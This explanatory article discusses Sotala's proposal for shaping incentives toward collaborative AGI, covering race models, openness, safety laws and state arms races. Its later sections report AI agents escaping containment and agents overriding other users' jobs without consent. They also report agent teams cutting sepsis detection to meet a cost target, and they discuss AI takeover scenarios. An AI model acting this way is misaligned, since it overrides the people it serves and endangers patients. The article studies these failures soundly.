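In the model, fast and careless development is better for everyone when the risk is below 33%, but efficient penalties can suppress it. Rewards do not have this side effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that strong penalties suit technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft.

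That conclusion doesn't transfer easily to AGI. A one-in-three chance of disaster counts as low in the model only because a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk and hurts nobody else. If a disaster also killed bystanders, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and over-regulation would be a smaller worry. The 2026 experiment on falling behind is a separate reason to be careful with penalties, because slowing a careless developer leaves it further behind and may make it more willing to take risks.

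### Should researchers write the rules first?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose *Alignment Newsletter* covered the post on 9 July 2018, doubted that governments should start the process. Shah was optimistic about developing AGI collaboratively, especially through cooperation among researchers, but expected regulation that started with government to be "aimed at the wrong problems". He preferred that some researchers develop guidelines and incentive structures. Others would accept these voluntarily, and governments might later turn them into law or companies might adopt them.

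Sotala replied that he wanted developers to take part, since the system was meant to help them create the environment they wanted. But voluntary arrangements work only as far as everyone has an incentive to follow them. In an arms race, everyone has an incentive to compete even if nobody wanted the race, and that same incentive keeps people from joining a pact to avoid it.

Shah was still unsure how the incentives would come about. His own plan was to start with a voluntary version that some people would adopt ("not everyone because incentives") and that would later become law. He understood Sotala to want to push for laws and consult researchers on drafting them. The two approaches seemed very different to him.

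Sotala answered that the question seemed to assume that AI developers faced no external incentives yet. He wrote that everyone always operates under some external incentives, and "if they're not intentionally designed ones, they are likely to be bad ones". He then restated his proposal in a way that matched neither description. He proposed asking AI researchers what their current incentives are like and how they could be better, and using whatever policy instruments are available to shift them. He gave existing liability law as an example. Shah said that this made sense.

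Sotala and Shah ended closer together than they began, but Sotala's restatement leaves out the trial period in Shah's plan, which would let researchers find out whether a guideline works before it becomes law. Sotala's objection is also strong, because the developers who most need a rule are the least likely to volunteer for it.

The history of other industries suggests that both were partly right, since an industry can write its own code of conduct but may need a regulator to back it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield compare two such codes. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, while chemical companies have Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose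 real sanctions.

### From voluntary frameworks to state law

AI safety frameworks have followed Shah's sequence quite closely. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) on the news site The Paypers, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes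 it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

In 2024, the AI industry fought California's SB 1047 with warnings about China. The bill would have required more than companies were already doing, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which largely wrote existing practice into law. The two bills differed in other ways too, but the outcome is what Shah would have predicted.

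Sotala's objection also holds up, since three states evidently didn't think voluntary publication was enough. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold, who heads American policy at the legal research organisation LawAI, said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

The laws are weak incentives. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, well under 1% of what it costs to train a leading model. SB 53 can also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less in it. None of these requirements rewards a company for helping a rival.

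These laws may help cooperation mainly by building trust. A company that can read its rivals' frameworks, and from 2028 can expect auditors to have checked them, has more reason to believe that the others are being careful, which raises p in the formula. But in the worked example above, raising p had no effect until a separate law made cutting corners cost more, and a fine of $1 million is unlikely to raise that cost enough.

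## Sharing research, and cooperation among many AI systems

Developers still have to decide what to share, however strongly the law encourages them to cooperate. Even if developers cooperated closely, states could start an arms race whatever their researchers wanted, and AI systems could work badly together. Sotala's post is about developers, and it does not discuss multipolar scenarios by name or cover how several AI systems would treat one another.

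### How open should developers be?

Openness means publishing research, code or capabilities. In *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, Sotala treats openness as one possible form of cooperation. He suggests distinguishing it from cooperation in general, because openness may make AI less safe even though cooperation in general may make it safer. But he finds it hard to picture developers cooperating closely while keeping their work secret, and thinks some openness may be unavoidable.

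Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, explained the danger of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which Sotala cites. If everyone has the same algorithms, he argues, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, so more developers stay close to the front. If making an AI system safe takes six months of extra work once everything else is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead can't. The more rivals are close behind, the more likely one of them is to skip the work. Close competition also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

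Sotala also quotes Bostrom's main argument on the other side. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if they lose the race, have less reason to put speed before safety, much as they would under an agreement to distribute the winnings. But this benefit is difficult to get without the danger. A developer could publish freely now and stop when the race gets close, but rivals who expect it to stop have no reason to count on a share. Bostrom writes that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment". He gave OpenAI as an example of a developer with openness built into its brand, and OpenAI has since tightened its control over what staff publish.

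Bostrom's suggestions also partly solve Sotala's puzzle about secrecy. Developers could own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. Each would give them a stake in a rival's success without requiring them to publish any code. They could also be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. These measures would reduce enmity without helping lagging developers catch up.

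One commenter on Sotala's post proposed that people working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) collaborate, while those working on capabilities are left "fumbling alone in the dark". The commenter thought researchers might do this unprompted, since someone who agrees with the idea has a reason to keep capabilities work private and to publish alignment work that could prevent somebody else's accident. Bostrom also considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He suggests that outside help may be especially valuable for safety because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about capability, where they get more objective feedback.

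### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Developers can also learn how capable their rivals are without seeing their code. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the version of the model worked through earlier, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They also solved a version in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

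| Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on the leader's margin, Δ (delta). If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stops competing once the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. Against a bitter rival (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead therefore accepts an 80% risk of disaster, and a leader that is 1 ahead accepts no risk.

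In this model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. But where enmity is low, as in the bottom row, teams that know only their own capability can be less safe than teams that know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more in some low-enmity races and to keep their knowledge private in more hostile ones, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

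Later in 2018, a LessWrong user called rk and the researcher Nuño Sempere questioned the assumption behind results like these. rk and Sempere (2018), in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, observe that the race model has a cliff in it. The team with the higher score always wins, so a team that is barely behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a sliver of safety. They replace the cliff with a slope, where extra effort only makes winning more likely. A developer should then move resources from safety to capabilities only if

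(relative fall in its chance of building a safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (share of expected value lost if the rival wins instead).

For example, suppose a transfer of staff would lower a developer's chance of building a safe AI from 80% to 76%, a relative fall of 5%, and raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative rise of 10%. The ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.5, so the transfer makes sense only if the developer would lose more than half of the value it expects from its own victory if a rival won instead. If the chance of winning rose only to 51%, the ratio would be 2.5, and the developer should leave its staff where they are even if it would gain nothing from a rival's victory.

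In a comment on their post, Rohin Shah applied this to the result about information. Full information is dangerous in the race model because it lets teams see exactly where the cliff is, whereas uncertainty smooths it out. Shah argued that such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. If so, letting developers know a little more about one another is probably harmless.

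*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later model that partly supports Shah. In the model, teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut more corners when they discover they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only when small leads usually decide the race. Small leads don't seem to decide much now, when several companies sell models of similar strength, but they could matter far more if AI systems began to speed up AI research and an early lead helped a team get further ahead.

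### What companies share now

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined whether this was happening. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. The commenter who wanted capabilities researchers to work in the dark would presumably support the redactions. But the public also needs such evidence to judge how little time it may have to prepare, which is why Bostrom thought openness about capabilities could do good.

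Evidence about danger can therefore also be evidence about how to make progress, and dividing research by subject doesn't resolve that. One compromise, which Anthropic had used before, is to show the evidence to an outside evaluator. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a survey of model use. METR had seen some of it. Rivals learn less this way, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't check.

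Companies share alignment research more freely. In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread when a model learns by trial and reward. The researchers predict that dividing the same amount of training among more varied tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward. Researchers at rival companies were still working together two months after OpenAI dismissed Balesni, who had been organising similar cooperation. But a company gives up much less by contributing to a joint paper than it would by slowing down.

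### Arms races between states

The first commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that nations could still have a military arms race even if most researchers collaborated. The commenter added that if there were several AI systems, they would have to cooperate too, which "isn't necessarily the same as cooperation between the researchers that build them". Sotala replied only to the commenter's request for a precedent, with his example of civil engineering.

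Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a state's own interest. A race would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. The winner might still be unable to dominate the losers. They think international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

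If they are right, a race between states is more a mistake than a collective action problem, and governments need persuading more than new incentives. That would be good news, but someone would still have to convince governments that see AI as a source of military power. A government has a strong reason to keep racing if it believes the winner would dominate, and nearly as strong a reason if it thinks its rival believes this.

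Researchers' norms affect this only indirectly, since a government can hire its own staff and classify their work. Bostrom's analysis suggests that openness could make a government takeover easier or harder. Openness about capabilities would help a government see when and where to take over a leading project. Openness about science and code would make a takeover harder by spreading AI development across more groups and countries, and it might also make research culture more hostile to government control. But it would also leave more competitors in the race.

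### One AI system or many

Sotala had dealt with the question of several AI systems when he summarised a 2008 debate for a book edition. In it, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow everything else. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself might very quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate contributions that spread through trade and copying, so that no project would get far ahead of the whole economy.

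The post's proposal would serve a different purpose in each of these futures. If Yudkowsky is right, collaborative norms have to hold until someone builds the first AGI, and what happens afterwards depends largely on that system. If Hanson is right, developers and their AI systems will keep dealing with one another, and the law can continue to reward those that cooperate. Norms could then fail for a while and still recover.

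*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys many proposals, including legal and economic controls. The idea, which owes much to Hanson, is to bring AGIs under the same laws and markets as people. AGIs that need laws to keep the peace among themselves would have a reason to uphold the laws that also protect humans. Like the post's method, this relies on outside incentives, but here the AI systems themselves respond to them. It works only while AGIs gain more from keeping the legal system than from breaking it or rewriting it without us.

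Bostrom doubts that this balance would last without a state strong enough to regulate the AI systems. He compares a world without such a state to seventeenth-century Europe, with AI systems as the strong states and human populations as small principalities seeking protection from the winning side. He also points out that competition among many modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. Openness could bring developers together, but if they all build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw, which would make them more likely to all fail in the same way.

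Having many owners also brings dangers. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that superintelligent AI could either cause suffering on a vast scale or help prevent it. Bostrom describes how competition might cause it if digital workers can suffer. Each owner would have an incentive to keep copying them until another copy would cost as much as it could earn by working as hard as possible. A country that passed laws to protect them could lose business to a country that didn't. This is the collective action problem Sotala describes, but it arises among the owners of AGI after it has been built, so an agreement between the original developers wouldn't be enough.

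Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, published in 2018, as the post was, comes closest to filling the gap. He argues that disaster could come by many routes, and that most of the discussion had concentrated on a single AI system seizing decisive power. People might give AI systems more autonomy because it is profitable, or because competitors already have. Power might also pass gradually to many AI systems together. This means the post's proposed norms about how developers build AI are too narrow. A company might develop its systems carefully and cooperate fully with its rivals, yet still come under pressure to take humans out of its decisions because those rivals had done so.

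### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Two studies from 2026 offer a partial test of the commenter's claim that cooperation between AI systems is a separate problem. In both, all the agents on a team ran on the same company's model, so rivalry between developers can't explain what went wrong.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users a separate agent and had the agents compete for something scarce. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline. In a third, an agent at a fully booked clinic could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment.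 The table gives the average results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value, and the clinic row shows the share of cases where the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
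| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared codebase | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Some of the failures resemble those of a badly run committee. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they could not message one another and in about 70% when they could. The agents without messaging probably did well because they could still read shared patient notes and the calendar.

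In other failures, agents overrode one another. In the computing setting, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether users had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A high group score therefore isn't proof of cooperation, because an agent can raise it by disregarding the other users.

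In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. One user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before the message reached its working context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in reruns without it.

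*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with a common goal do better, using teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the teams built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

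Teams chose money more often than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software built by a team than for software built by one agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so the problem doesn't consistently grow with capability. A developer can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on only one task.

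Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The programmers often worked only on their own part of the software without testing the whole, and when they found a harmful result they were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis covering several models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the news recommender less well.

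Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. Teams improved most reliably when the manager wrote down what safety required and put one programmer in charge of it, with authority to change anyone's code. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent told to take responsibility for safety. For AI agents too, a clear rule and someone responsible for enforcing it worked better than relying on each member's good intentions.

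These results support the first commenter, since even agents from a single developer failed to cooperate well. Neither study tested agents built by rival companies or anything like AGI, so the problems could be better or worse in the multipolar scenarios that Sotala wrote about. Which remedies are possible also depends on who controls the agents. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own team of agents, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents belong to different people, there may be nobody to appoint one. Even without a leader, a platform could enforce a rule that agents read their messages before acting. If their agents are to meet on many platforms, rival developers would have to agree on such rules in advance, and Sotala's incentives could reward that cooperation.
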